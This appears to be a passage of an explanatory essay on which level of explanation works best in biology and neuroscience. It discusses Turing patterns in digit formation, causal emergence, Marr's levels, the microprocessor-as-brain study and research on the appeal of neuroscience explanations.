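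The same approach explains why animals help their relatives. According to a rule from the biologist W. D. Hamilton, an allele for helping spreads if

rb > c

Here c is the number of offspring the helper gives up, b is the number its relative gains, and r is how closely they are related, which is ½ for full siblings. If a bird gives up one chick so that its full sister can raise three more, then rb = ½ × 3 = 1.5, which is greater than c = 1, so the allele spreads.

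Ball accepts all of this. He told Conversations with Tyler that the gene-centred view is a valid and productive model of how alleles spread, and that he objects only when people treat it as the basis for understanding life, because "there is no life in that picture". He said that cells replicate genes, which don't replicate themselves. The alleles of one gene compete, but the genes in a genome have to work together to make an organism. The word "gene" also changes meaning between fields. Evolutionary geneticists can treat a gene as any unit of DNA that varies and is inherited, while molecular biologists find that genes overlap and have blurred edges.

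Dawkins had already granted some of these points. He compared genes to oarsmen in a racing boat, who win only if they row well together, and later wrote that *The Cooperative Gene* would have been a good title too. He also compared the genome to a recipe rather than a blueprint, since nobody can match each word of a recipe to a crumb of the cake. So the two men disagree less about the facts than the titles of their books suggest.

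Hamilton's rule works without an account of how an allele makes a bird help its sister. Likewise, an allele that gives mice an extra toe will spread if mice with the extra toe have more offspring, however the embryo produces it. Because the gene-centred model leaves out these mechanisms, it applies widely but can't explain how an embryo makes a toe.

### How a pattern can space itself

Fingers begin as rods of cartilage in the limb bud, a small paddle of cells on the side of the embryo. For decades, most biologists explained where each finger forms with a model Lewis Wolpert proposed in 1969. In his model, a chemical spreads from one side of the tissue, so its concentration falls with distance, and each cell uses the concentration to determine its position. In the limb, the chemical seemed to be a protein called Sonic hedgehog, or Shh, which comes from the little-finger side.

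Mice that lack Shh have stubby limbs with a single digit, as this account would suggest. But in 2002 researchers also removed a second gene, Gli3, which was thought to counteract Shh. UW–Madison's *Rethinking the evolution of limbs and digits* reports that the researchers were greatly surprised to find that these mice had as many as 11 digits, which looked essentially the same. So Shh helps make the digits different from one another, but a limb can form digits without it.

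The mathematician Alan Turing had described in 1952 how a regular pattern could form without any addresses. The usual version has two substances, an activator and an inhibitor:

1. Cells all over the tissue produce a little of both. The activator makes cells produce more of both substances, and the inhibitor makes them produce less activator.
2. By chance, one spot has slightly more activator than its surroundings. The cells there produce still more, so the small difference grows into a peak.
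3. These cells also produce more inhibitor, which spreads faster than the activator and prevents other peaks from forming nearby.
4. Further away, the inhibitor is too dilute to do this, so another peak can form.

The result is a row of peaks at roughly equal distances. In a limb bud, each peak would become a digit. Along a line x, if a is the amount of activator and h is the amount of inhibitor, then

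∂a/∂t = f(a, h) + Dₐ ∂²a/∂x²

∂h/∂t = g(a, h) + Dₕ ∂²h/∂x²

The functions f and g give the rates at which cells produce the substances, less the rates at which the substances break down, and Dₐ and Dₕ measure how fast they spread. If both substances spread four times as fast, the pattern keeps its shape but becomes twice as wide. The width of the tissue doesn't appear in the equations. It only limits how many peaks have room to form:

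number of digits ≈ width of the limb bud ÷ spacing of the pattern

The numbers in this table are invented, but they show what the formula implies.

| Width of the limb bud | Spacing | Digits |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 mm | 0.3 mm | 5 |
| 1.8 mm | 0.3 mm | 6 |
| 1.5 mm | 0.15 mm | 10 |
| 3 mm | 0.6 mm | 5 |

### What the genes change

Biologists have evidence for each kind of change in the table. *A Turing Model for Self-Organizing Digit Skeletogenesis*, an Oxford University Press textbook supplement, gives large dogs as an example of a wider limb bud. Saint Bernards and Great Pyrenees often have an extra toe, apparently because their limb buds have enough cells to form one. Researchers have linked the extra toe in Great Pyrenees to a variant of the gene Alx4.

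In the 1980s the biologists Pere Alberch and Emily Gale reduced the size of limb buds in frogs and salamanders without changing any genes. They used colchicine, a drug that stops cells from dividing. The feet grew smaller and often lacked toes. The formula predicts this result for a narrower bud, though colchicine may have other effects on an embryo.

To change the spacing between digits, Rushikesh Sheth and colleagues (2012) took mice that already had extra digits because they lacked Gli3, and removed more and more of the distal Hox genes, which are active near the tip of the limb. With each reduction, the mice grew more digits, but their paws were no wider, so the digits were thinner and closer together. According to *Making and shaping endochondral and intramembranous bones*, mice that had lost almost all of these genes grew up to 14 digits. This is hard to explain if each digit has its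 own address, because removing a gene should then delete or move particular digits rather than add more.

Sheth's team hadn't identified the activator or the inhibitor. In *Digit patterning is controlled by a Bmp-Sox9-Wnt Turing network* (2014), Raspopovic, Marcon and colleagues proposed three molecules that could fill these roles. They started from Sox9, a protein that cells need to form cartilage, and compared cells in the future digits, where the Sox9 gene is active, with cells in the gaps between them. Genes related to two signalling proteins, Bmp and Wnt, were much more active in the gaps. Earlier work had shown that Bmp increases Sox9 and that Wnt reduces it. The team kept those two links fixed, tried every possible arrangement of the others, and looked for the simplest one that produced the observed pattern.

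*Self-organization in the limb* (Cooper, 2015) explains the network the team chose. Bmp switches on Sox9, and Sox9 suppresses Wnt, which would otherwise suppress Sox9. A small rise in Sox9 therefore leads to a further rise. But Sox9 also reduces the production of Bmp, so the rise can't spread across the whole paw. In a simulation, the three molecules alone produce a pattern much like the one that limb cells form in a dish. The team had to add the Hox genes and a gradient of another protein, Fgf, to get stripes that look like digits.

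The model may also explain why large and small mice both have five toes. In the simulation, higher levels of Hox and Fgf make the limb bud larger and the digits thicker, so the width and the spacing grow together, as in the last row of the table. An extra toe appears only if the limb bud grows without a matching increase in spacing, so the example of the dogs is consistent with the model.

In all of these cases, genes affect the number of digits by changing the width of the limb bud or the spacing of the digits. Someone who knew the width and spacing could predict roughly how many digits would form, and learning which gene had changed would add little, so the pattern nearly screens off the genes for this question. A mutation and a drug can both remove a toe by making the limb bud smaller, which is an example of multiple realisation.

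A gene's effect on the number of digits can also depend on other genes. In *The formation of the thumb requires direct modulation of Gli3 transcription*, Bastida, Pérez-Gómez and colleagues studied mice that lacked only one Hox gene, Hoxa13, and found that they were missing the equivalent of the thumb. Yet removing Hoxa13 from mice without Gli3 adds digits. This makes it hard to see Hoxa13 as an instruction to build a certain number of digits.

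The Turing account still has gaps. Raspopovic and colleagues assumed, from work on other tissues, that Bmp spreads faster than Wnt. Their model doesn't explain the order in which digits appear, which in mice seems to be fourth, second, fifth, third, first. Horses and camels are harder to explain. Cooper points out that their early limb buds look wide enough for more digits than they form, and that the few digits they have are unusually thick. The digits may be spaced more widely, but nobody had measured this when she wrote.

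*Periodic pattern formation during embryonic development* describes some biologists' view that the digits begin as spots and lengthen into stripes as the limb grows. Another review, *Evolutionary pathway and genetic mechanisms of fin-to-limb transition in vertebrates*, still calls the Turing account a hypothesis. The evidence that digits form a self-spacing pattern is strong, but the evidence for these three molecules in particular is weaker. Grall, Feregrino and colleagues (2024), in *Self-organized BMP signaling dynamics underlie the development and evolution of digit segmentation*, found that a Turing system also sets the pattern of joints within each digit. The human thumb has one such joint, and the second digit of some whales has more than ten.

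A pattern of identical peaks can't explain why a thumb differs from a little finger (textbook extract, Oxford University Press). Biologists still explain that difference with gradients such as Shh, so Wolpert's idea still applies to the question of which digit is which.

The pattern also doesn't explain why five became the standard number. All living four-limbed vertebrates descend from an ancestor with five digits, but some of the earliest known had more, such as *Acanthostega*, which had eight on each front limb. The explanation is historical, like Hans Jenny's explanation of why two regions have different soils.

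### When one gene is the right level

A single gene can be the best answer when a question about the hand draws a different contrast. People with synpolydactyly have fused fingers and often an extra one. *A Review of the Genetics and Pathogenesis of Syndactyly in Humans* describes research linking the condition to mutations in HOXD13. If a doctor asks why one child in a family has an extra finger and her brother doesn't, the mutation is a good answer. Both children's limb buds formed digits by the same process, so that process doesn't explain the difference.

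Sickle cell disease, Ball's example of a single-gene condition, is even clearer. One changed letter in the gene for part of haemoglobin puts one wrong amino acid in the protein. When oxygen is low, the faulty molecules stick together in long fibres, which bend red blood cells into stiff crescents that can block small blood vessels. Everyone who inherits two copies of the variant has the disease, and correcting the letter would remove its cause.

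The first CRISPR treatment for sickle cell disease, which British and American regulators approved in late 2023, leaves the mutation in place and restarts production of foetal haemoglobin, which the mutation doesn't affect. Humans make this form before birth, and a protein called BCL11A later shuts down most of its production. Doctors take blood stem cells from the patient, cut a stretch of DNA that keeps BCL11A active in developing red cells, and return the cells to the body. The treatment works at the level of DNA, but scientists could design it only because they understood how blood cells switch from one form of haemoglobin to the other.

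Ball places the real cause of most common conditions at a higher level than genes. He explained on Conversations with Tyler that researchers link traits such as height and conditions such as heart disease to hundreds or thousands of genes. Editing them all would be impractical, and the side effects would be unpredictable because each gene has several functions.

The number of genes involved doesn't by itself show that the cause lies at a higher level. A 2022 study of 5.4 million people found about 12,000 variants linked to height. In people of European ancestry, a score that adds up their small effects accounts for about 40 per cent of the variation in height. A cause can therefore be spread over thousands of parts and still lie at the level of those parts. To show that a higher level explains more, one would need to find a quantity through which many different genes have their effect, such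 as the spacing of the digits.

A common disease with many causes, such as heart disease, can also have a good treatment aimed at one gene. Some people are born with a broken copy of a gene called PCSK9. In one American study, Black participants with such a copy had 28 per cent less LDL cholesterol than others and 88 per cent less coronary heart disease. Doctors now prescribe drugs that block the protein the gene makes, and early trials of treatments that switch off the gene in the liver have also lowered cholesterol. These treatments work because PCSK9 affects heart disease through a higher-level quantity, the amount of LDL in the blood. So Ball is right that doctors need to understand the higher level, but they may still do best to intervene at a lower one.

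### Noble's heart cell

The Oxford physiologist Denis Noble has long defended the more general claim that, a priori, no level of causation is privileged. He called this biological relativity in a 2012 paper. His main example is the heartbeat, which he first modelled on a computer in 1960.

The heart cells that set its rhythm have protein channels in their membranes that let charged atoms in and out. This flow changes the voltage across the whole cell's membrane, and the voltage in turn opens or closes the channels. When Noble holds the voltage constant in his model, the channels settle into a steady state and the rhythm stops, even though every protein is still there. He concludes that the cell affects its proteins as much as they affect the cell.

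A reductionist can reply that the voltage is just the result of where the charged atoms are, so the model shows only that the arrangement of the parts matters. Nobody in the debate denies that. But the example does show that a list of the proteins, or of their genes, would not explain the rhythm.

The words "a priori" also matter in Noble's thesis, because they mean that there is no reason to favour one level before anyone has studied the question. Afterwards there may be a very good reason, as with sickle cell disease. If the thesis meant that every level contributes equally to every outcome, that disease would refute it.

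Noble reviewed *How Life Works* warmly in *Nature* in 2024. Other biologists have been less impressed. Laurence Moran, a biochemist at the University of Toronto who thinks about 90 per cent of the human genome is junk, objects that Ball credits too much of it with a function. His objection matters for how biologists should describe the genome, but much less for the argument about levels, because the limb would need the right spacing to make five digits whether or not most of its DNA was useful.

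### Can a higher level carry more causal information?

Ball also appeals to causal emergence, a mathematical theory that the neuroscientist Erik Hoel and colleagues developed starting in 2013. The theory is meant to show that a higher-level description can capture causes better than a complete lower-level one. In Quanta Magazine's *A Theory of Reality as More Than the Sum of Its Parts* (2017), Simon DeDeo, an information theorist who wasn't involved in the work, said that beliefs and desires are the real causes of what people do, and that a finer description would miss them.

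The theory depends on a quantity called effective information, or EI. To calculate it, a researcher imagines setting a system to each of its possible states equally often, and asks how much knowing the state she set would tell her about the next one. The answer is in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. In symbols,

EI = H(E) − H(E | C)

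H(E) is her uncertainty about the next state if she doesn't know how she set the system, and H(E | C) is her average uncertainty if she does.

One of Hoel's examples has four states. From state 1, 2 or 3, the system moves to one of those three at random, each with a probability of one third. From state 4, it always stays in state 4. If she sets each state a quarter of the time, then all four are equally likely to come next, so H(E) is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. If she knows that she set state 1, 2 or 3, she still can't tell which of three states will follow, an uncertainty of log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. If she set state 4, she has no uncertainty. The average is

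¾ × 1.58 + ¼ × 0 ≈ 1.19 bits

so EI is 2 − 1.19, or about 0.81 bits.

If we group states 1, 2 and 3 as A and call state 4 B, then A always leads to A and B always leads to B. If she sets A half the time and B the other half, H(E) is 1 bit and H(E | C) is 0, so EI is 1 bit. The less detailed description has more effective information, and Hoel calls this gain causal emergence.

In *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn’t)*, the computer scientist Aaronson objects that this is only a "normalization issue". He notes that the system starts in A three quarters of the time in the first calculation, but only half of the time in the second. If both calculations describe the same experiment, the difference disappears.

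| How she sets the system | EI with four states | EI with two groups |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the four states equally often | 0.81 bits | 0.81 bits |
| A and B equally often, with states 1 to 3 sharing A's half | 1 bit | 1 bit |

Hoel compares the top left figure with the bottom right one. Aaronson says that someone who knows the exact state can always predict at least as much as someone who knows only the group, because they can work out the group from the state.

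Hoel replies in *A primer on causal emergence* that this criticism misunderstands the theory. In *Causal Emergence 2.0* (Hoel, 2025), he gives a reason for using different settings. Someone testing whether a light switch controls a bulb gives "on" and "off" equal weight, regardless of how many arrangements of atoms correspond to each. That is a sensible way to test a switch, but it supports the second row of the table, where the detailed description does just as well.

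Hoel's paper also lists Frederick Eberhardt and Lin Lin Lee among the critics of the uniform setting. They further object that the theory can group states that have quite different effects. Suppose we change the four-state system slightly, so that state 1 leads to state 2, state 2 to state 3, and state 3 to state 1, each with a probability of 60 per cent. The remaining 40 per cent is split equally between the other two states in the group. EI is then about 0.97 bits for the four states and still 1 bit for the two groups. The groups therefore score higher, although they hide the fact that state 1 usually leads to state 2.

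Even if one accepts the measure, it may describe an investigator's knowledge better than it describes the world. EI measures how much someone learns from an intervention, and the investigator chooses the uniform setting. A critic can agree that the grouped description is more informative to work with but deny that the group has any power its members lack.

The 2025 revision of the theory is meant to avoid these problems. It uses two ideas that many measures of causation share. A cause is sufficient to the extent that the effect follows when the cause occurs, and necessary to the extent that the effect doesn't occur without it. With the uniform setting, one version of the new score equals EI divided by its highest possible value, which is 2 bits for four states and 1 bit for two. The revised theory also no longer identifies a single best level. Instead, it measures what each step up adds,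 one grouping at a time.

| Description of the four-state system | Score | What this step adds |
|---|---|---|
| Four separate states | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| 1 and 2 grouped | 0.58 | 0.17 |
| 1, 2 and 3 grouped | 1.00 | 0.42 |

The lowest level now keeps some of the credit, which fits Ball's and Noble's view better than the old theory did. Hoel also says that the gains don't depend on the uniform setting. That is true in this example, where the score still rises from 0.41 to 0.81 if we use Aaronson's first setting throughout. But the information is 0.81 bits in both cases, and the score rises only because the grouped description has fewer outcomes to distinguish, which makes 0.81 bits a larger share of the total. A forecast that the system will stay in A is more certain than a forecast of which state it will move to, but it is also less specific. It is therefore the better answer to a question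 about A, but it can't answer a question about state 2.

*Engineering Emergence* (Jansma and Hoel, 2025) extends the theory from a single path of groupings to all of a system's scales. It classifies systems as top-heavy or bottom-heavy, depending on which scales contribute most, and shows how to design a system with emergence at chosen scales.

Evidence from living things is less direct. The review *Emergence* (2025) reports that Klein and colleagues applied the older measure to maps of which proteins interact in more than 1,800 species, and found that many-celled organisms generally had more causal emergence than single-celled ones. The method treats each map as a network that a walker crosses at random, so the results reveal more about how each network is connected than about what would happen if someone changed a protein in a cell.

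Hoel concedes that causal emergence vanishes if every state leads with certainty to a next state that no other state leads to. The exact states of an isolated system in classical physics behave this way, so a higher level would add nothing. He answers that this would apply only to a model of the whole universe, which nobody could intervene on from outside, and that scientists' models of smaller systems nearly always contain some uncertainty. That is true of models of any limb bud, but it also means that how much emergence a researcher finds depends partly on what she leaves out of the model.

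## The brain, and a microprocessor studied as if it were one

Biologists who study limb buds can count the fingers they have to explain, but it is much harder to say what a piece of brain produces. A neuroscientist can record every electrical pulse a neuron (a nerve cell) sends and still not know what the pulses are for. David Marr, a British neuroscientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thought his field had got stuck for this reason. In *Vision*, published in 1982, two years after his death, he proposed that anyone who studies a brain, or any other machine that processes information, has to explain it at three levels.

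### Marr's cash register

Marr's first example was a cash register. At the top level, which he called computational theory, someone explains what the register does and why. It adds up prices, and addition is the right operation because of what people expect of a bill:

- someone who buys nothing pays nothing;
- the order in which the cashier enters the goods makes no difference;
- splitting the goods into two piles and paying for each separately doesn't change what the shopper pays in all;
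- someone who buys an item and returns it for a refund has paid nothing.

A register that multiplied prices would charge £1 for ten £1 pens bought together but £10 if the shopper paid for them one at a time, which breaks the third rule.

The middle level, procedure, covers how the register represents numbers and what steps it takes to combine them. To add 27 and 15 in ordinary numerals, a cashier adds 7 and 5, writes 2, carries 1 and gets 42. In Roman numerals she could pool the symbols of XXVII and XV to get XXXVVII, then exchange the two Vs for an X. The bottom level is the hardware, such as cogs, transistors or the cashier's brain.

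Many procedures can therefore carry out the same computation, and one procedure can run on many kinds of hardware, which is why Marr called the levels only "loosely related". But even if we can't open the machine, its mistakes and speed may still give evidence of its procedure. A cashier who adds 27 and 15 but forgets to carry gets 32, which is ten too low. If she counts up from 27 on her fingers, a slip is more likely to give 41 or 43, and she takes longer when the second number is larger. Tim Coe similarly worked out the Pentium's method of division from its wrong answers.

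Marr's levels are three ways of describing the same machine, not sets of objects nested by size. The sum, the method and the cogs all belong to descriptions of the whole register, and a single adder inside it also has its own job, method and hardware. So a neuroscientist who switches from studying a brain region to studying its cells has moved to a smaller size, but may have been asking about hardware all along.

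Marr thought that studying neurons alone was as futile as trying to understand how birds fly by studying only feathers, as the philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta (2022) recounts in *Artifacts and levels of abstraction*. Without some idea of what the whole system is for, a researcher can't tell which details matter.

### Donkey Kong transistors

This advice is hard to test on brains because nobody has the correct explanation of a brain to compare with a scientist's attempt. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) instead applied the standard methods of neuroscience to a chip that engineers already understand at every level. They chose the MOS 6502, a 1970s processor that ran the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari games console.

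A team of enthusiasts had already dissolved the casings of several 6502s in hot sulphuric acid, photographed the silicon through a microscope and worked out how the 3,510 transistors that do the switching are connected. Their map was good enough for a simulation that runs commercial games. The simulation gives the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire, or about 1.5 gigabytes of data a second. At the time, most brain recordings covered a few hundred cells for tens of minutes.

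Jonas and Kording treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as three kinds of behaviour. The simulated chip started each game and ran it for ten seconds of game time. Nobody played the games, because the simulation was too slow and had no controls.

Neuroscientists have learned a great deal from what people and animals can't do after brain damage, so Jonas and Kording damaged the chip by forcing one transistor at a time to stay on, then checked whether it still drew the first frame of each game.

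| Effect of forcing a transistor on | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| All three games still start | 1,565 |
| One game fails | 186 |
| Two games fail | 200 |
| All three games fail | 1,560 |

(These published counts add up to 3,511, one too many.)

Jonas and Kording call it "grossly misleading" to conclude from the 186 that the chip has Donkey Kong transistors and Space Invaders transistors, because the transistors belong to simple circuits such as adders, which are not specific to any one game. If Donkey Kong were the only one of the three games to subtract before drawing its first frame, a transistor needed for subtraction would look like a Donkey Kong transistor, even though many other games would need it too.

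Intervention found the right level for each of the computer faults but failed here, even though the interventions were clean and their results were true. The stuck transistor explains why Donkey Kong won't start on a damaged chip when it starts on an intact one. But the researchers wanted to know what the transistor does in a working chip. They recorded only whether the first frame appeared, and a transistor could affect that in hundreds of ways. Damage to the processor also couldn't have explained what makes Donkey Kong different from Pitfall, because both games ran on the same processor and the difference was in their programs.

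### Complete data, poor explanations

Jonas and Kording also tried six methods that neuroscientists use to find structure in brains.

| Method | What they found in the chip | What was wrong with it |
|---|---|---|
| Sort the parts by how they are connected | Several apparent types of transistor | The chip has only one physical type |
| Compare each part's activity with the brightness of the latest pixel | Some transistors strongly "tuned" to particular brightnesses | None of the five they display is directly related to pixel brightness |
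| Look for correlations among 64 transistors | Pairs nearly unrelated, but the group coordinated | Brains give the same result, though the chip's parts interact far more simply |
| Average the activity over a region | Rhythms like brain waves, different in each region | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Test whether activity in one region predicts activity in another | Some real connections | It also missed a real one and reported a false one |
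| Summarise all the activity as six patterns | Matches with the chip's clock and its read-write signal | They don't explain how the chip processes information |

Tuning is a classic tool in vision research, where some neurons respond most to edges at a particular angle. In the chip, the apparent tuning to brightness probably arose because both the picture and the transistors' activity changed as a game moved between stages. Similarly, cold weather raises both a shop's heating bill and its coat sales.

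The test of prediction between regions is called Granger causality. X Granger-causes Y if the past of X and Y together predicts Y better than the past of Y alone. A falling barometer could pass this test because it helps predict storms, but it doesn't cause them. In the chip, the test correctly showed that the registers, which hold the numbers in use, affect the accumulator, which collects results. But when the chip ran Pitfall, the test missed the accumulator's effect on the registers.

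The six patterns did best, but Jonas and Kording recognised the clock among them by comparing each pattern with 25 signals whose purpose they already knew, and neuroscientists don't have such a list for the brain.

The data were complete at only one level. A computer with the map of connections can predict every voltage in the chip, yet none of the analyses produced the idea of an adder, a register or an instruction. Similarly, nobody can identify a NAND gate from its currents without knowing which voltage stands for 1. Jonas and Kording say they could have searched for adders if they had known the chip had some. That knowledge comes from Marr's upper levels, and collecting more voltages wouldn't have supplied it.

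Someone might still be able to work back from transistors to their purpose. Ken Shirriff did so with the Pentium's division table, using a microscope, but he knew which method of division he was looking for. Jonas and Kording hope for methods that search for hierarchical structure, and they think damaging transistors would have been more informative if they had also controlled which instructions the chip was running.

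Some researchers doubted that the chip was a fair test. Gaël Varoquaux, who develops machine-learning methods for brain imaging, told The Economist in 2017 that the 6502 was about as different from a brain as it could be, since it works through its instructions one at a time. He added that neuroscience has made progress, for example on how the visual system handles lines and shapes. Jonas and Kording had anticipated the first objection and argued that many of the differences should make the chip easier to understand. The chip does exactly the same thing every time and has one type of transistor, while a human brain has hundreds of types of neuron.

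Damage to one region can be more informative in a large brain than in a general-purpose processor, because the brain's regions are more specialised. The processor uses the same adder for every game. Destroying the primary visual cortex, at the back of the head, leaves people blind or nearly so. Jonas and Kording would rightly say that this shows where vision happens, not how. The location is still worth knowing, and it may be all a surgeon needs.

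So the experiment is strong evidence that finding tuning curves and rhythms doesn't by itself show that a researcher has understood anything, because a chip produces them too. It is much weaker evidence that the methods fail on brains. To show that, someone would have to test the methods on a well-understood system that works more like a brain.

### Starting with behaviour

Also in 2017, the neurologist John Krakauer and four colleagues argued in the journal *Neuron* that neuroscientists should analyse a behaviour carefully before they look for the circuits behind it. New tools let researchers switch chosen neurons on and off, and Krakauer's team thought many researchers had come to believe they had explained a behaviour once they found the neurons it requires. The Donkey Kong transistors illustrate the problem, because finding that the game requires them does not explain how it works.

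Parkinson's disease shows what the alternative can offer. People with the disease move slowly, and a natural guess is that their brains can no longer produce fast, accurate movements. In 2007 Pietro Mazzoni, Anna Hristova and Krakauer asked patients to reach for targets at set speeds. The patients were as accurate as healthy people at the same speed, but they needed more attempts to produce enough movements that were fast enough. This suggests that the disease makes the brain less willing to spend effort on speed. A neuroscientist who knows this has a reason to look for circuits that weigh effort against reward, as well as for circuits that control muscles. (Doctors still treat the slowness with a drug that the brain turns into dopamine, so here too the best level for treatment can be lower than the level that describes what has gone wrong.)

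Studying behaviour first has limits, because different procedures can carry out the same computation, in brains as well as in cash registers. Barn owls and gerbils both locate sounds partly by the tiny difference in when a sound reaches each ear. Owls seem to use a row of neurons, each of which responds best to a different delay. In gerbils, the evidence suggests that the brain compares the activity of two large groups of neurons, one on each side. Watching the animals turn their heads would not have been enough to reveal this difference.

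### Are tidy levels only for machines?

Krakauer and his colleagues assumed that Marr's levels apply to brains. Chirimuuta, at the University of Edinburgh, doubts that they apply nearly as well as people think. She notes that Marr finishes explaining his levels before he mentions any case from neuroscience, and that he keeps writing "machine" and "device". She also draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who pointed out that the three levels match the stages of an engineering project. An engineer decides what a machine should do, outlines how it will do it, and then builds it. A cash register has three neat levels because someone went through those stages to make it, which didn't happen with the brain.

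The best argument that brains have tidy levels anyway comes, in her view, from the social scientist Herbert Simon. In 1962 he imagined two watchmakers whose watches have 1,000 parts each. Customers keep telephoning, and an unfinished assembly falls apart whenever its maker answers. Tempus puts each watch together in one go. Hora builds stable groups of ten parts, then joins ten of these groups into a larger one, and so on. If the chance of an interruption is 1 in 100 for each part added, then the chances of finishing are

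Tempus, a whole watch: 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004

Hora, a group of ten: 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90

Tempus finishes about one watch in 23,000 attempts, while Hora seldom loses more than a few minutes' work. Simon reasoned that evolution must also have built complex organisms out of stable parts, and that these parts would interact only weakly with each other. Scientists could then study each part separately, and ignore most of what happens inside the parts when they study the whole.

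Chirimuuta replies that evolution, unlike a watchmaker, often gives a part that does one job another as well, so connections build up between parts at different levels. The philosophers William Bechtel and Leonardo Bich call the result a heterarchy, a network in which influence runs in many directions and no part is in overall control. Computer designers keep the components that process information apart from those that supply power or hold the machine together, but in a brain it often isn't clear which parts do which job. Chirimuuta also thinks that details such as the thousands of proteins at the junctions between neurons probably matter to how people think.

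She slightly overstates the contrast on the machine side, since large programs such as Microsoft Word are also the result of years of patching, as she admits in a footnote. But a programmer can still usually ignore the chip, so her objection is hardest to answer where it concerns the line between function and hardware.

That line holds up surprisingly well in a small piece of nervous system that drives the stomach muscles of crabs and lobsters. Some of its neurons fire in a repeating sequence of three phases. In 2004 Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder simulated about 20 million versions of this circuit, varying the cell types and connection strengths. More than 400,000 of them produced a rhythm like that of a real lobster, though their underlying properties varied widely. The same function can run on many kinds of hardware here, even though no engineer designed it to. But when Marder's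 group warmed the circuits of living crabs, the phases kept their proportions only up to about 23°C. Above that, the rhythm broke down in ways that differed between animals. The higher-level description therefore works only within a range, as with air and the Knudsen number.

The line fails in the case of glia, brain cells that scientists long regarded as mere support for neurons. In 2019 a team led by Misha Ahrens put young zebrafish in a virtual reality where swimming got them nowhere. After many failed attempts, a fish gives up for a while. The team found that certain glial cells became more active as the failures added up. Activating these cells made the fish stop swimming, and disabling them made the fish less likely to give up. A researcher who had classed glia as infrastructure would have left out the cells that keep track of the failures.

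Marr could have accepted this result, because "add up the failures and stop when there are too many" is a procedure, and the discovery was about which cells carry it out. The zebrafish result shows that nobody can safely decide in advance which hardware matters, and Chirimuuta's objection is convincing to that extent, but the result doesn't show that brains lack Marr's levels.

Sleepiness is a harder case for Marr, because the energy supply itself affects performance. Cells run on a molecule called ATP. As they use it during the day, a related molecule called adenosine builds up around neurons and makes people drowsy. Coffee keeps people awake mainly because its caffeine blocks adenosine's effects. If a bookkeeper makes more mistakes in her sums at midnight than at noon, "she was tired" may be enough of an explanation. But a description of how she adds can't explain why coffee helped her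 and decaffeinated coffee didn't.

Chirimuuta thinks simplifications such as levels may be unavoidable for people with limited minds, and useful for prediction and technology, so she doesn't ask neuroscientists to give them up. She objects to the inference that, because it helps to describe the brain as a computer, the brain really is one.

### The appeal of lower-level detail

Chirimuuta worries about scientists who leave out too much detail. Psychologists have studied whether readers make the opposite mistake, preferring an explanation that includes lower-level detail even when the detail adds nothing to the explanation.

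In *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (2008), Weisberg, Keil and colleagues asked people to rate explanations of psychological findings. One finding was the "curse of knowledge": people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that people have trouble switching to someone else's point of view. The bad one was that people make more mistakes when they judge what others know, which only repeats the finding. Some participants saw versions that also mentioned brain scans and the frontal lobes, which scientists already knew to be involved in self-knowledge.

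The addition is irrelevant because the question is why people overestimate what others know rather than estimating it correctly. They would presumably use their frontal lobes in either case, so mentioning the frontal lobes can't explain the difference.

The researchers asked 81 people without training in the subject, 22 students on a neuroscience course and 48 experts to rate explanations from −3 to 3. Among the untrained, adding neuroscience raised the average rating of bad explanations from −0.73 to 0.16 but barely changed the rating of good ones. That increase is more than half the gap between their ratings of good and bad explanations that didn't mention the brain. Neuroscience also swayed the students. It didn't sway the experts, and they rated good explanations lower when these included useless neuroscience.

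Perhaps readers like any explanation that refers to a lower level. Pictures of brains don't seem to account for the appeal of brain-based explanations. An early study suggested that pictures make an article more convincing, but Farah and Hook (2013), in *The Seductive Allure of "Seductive Allure"*, found little support for this in later research. Jargon doesn't account for the appeal either, since plain words such as "brain scans" work as well as technical ones.

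Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor, in *Examining the Specificity of the Seductive Allure Effect*, tested this idea with six sciences ordered much like Oppenheim and Putnam's layers, from social science through psychology, neuroscience, biology and chemistry to physics. (The team also published the finding in *Cognition* in 2016.) One item was about why male lizards bob their heads when another male is near. The good explanation was that they are defending territory. The version with lower-level detail added that aggression goes with raised testosterone. Experts in each science checked that such additions explained nothing further.

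The final sample had 259 people, 147 from an online marketplace and 112 of them undergraduates. Each rated 12 explanations, either all with lower-level detail or all without it. Explanations with the detail averaged 1.26 on the same scale, and those without it 1.04. That difference of 0.22 is small compared with the 1.23 difference between good and bad explanations. When the team analysed each science separately, the effect was statistically significant only for psychology. It went the same way for the four sciences below psychology but was reversed for social science, where adding psychology to an explanation of social behaviour made people rate it slightly lower.

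Prestige may better explain that pattern, which doesn't fit a simple preference for lower-level explanations. The same participants ranked neuroscience above even physics for rigour, difficulty and standing, and ranked psychology well below both.

Later studies have mostly confirmed that irrelevant neuroscience makes psychological explanations seem better. *Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) reports a preregistered online study of 430 people. Those with less expertise rated explanations higher when they included irrelevant neuroscience, and the effect shrank as expertise rose. The paper also cites a meta-analysis of 60 experiments with about 13,800 participants, which found a mild effect on laypeople.

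But the effect depends heavily on the example. From 2008 to 2022, Väth and colleagues also gave the curse-of-knowledge example to 887 biology and biochemistry students in Göttingen, who rated the explanations on a scale from −2 to 2. Adding irrelevant neuroscience lowered the rating of the good explanation from 0.83 to 0.28 and hardly changed that of the bad one. In the online study, ratings varied about as much between examples as between good and bad explanations.

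The broader claim, that lower-level detail appeals to people in every science, has held up less well in replications. Wilson, Lonergan and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reductive Information Increase Satisfaction With Scientific Explanations?*, did not find the effect in three experiments planned in advance, some of which used the original materials. They suggest that the effect may be weaker than people thought, or may be fading. An earlier student replication, which the research network FORRT lists under *The seductive allure is a reductive allure*, also failed to find it. That replication is weaker evidence, because it also didn't clearly detect the largest effect in the original study, the difference between good and bad explanations.

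Even where the effect is real, these experiments measure how people rate explanations written by someone else, not how they choose a level. Hopkins and colleagues report early results from a study that came closer to measuring that choice, in which people picked the methods they thought would be useful for investigating various phenomena. People chose methods from the phenomenon's own science 46 per cent of the time, and from the science just below it 37 per cent of the time.

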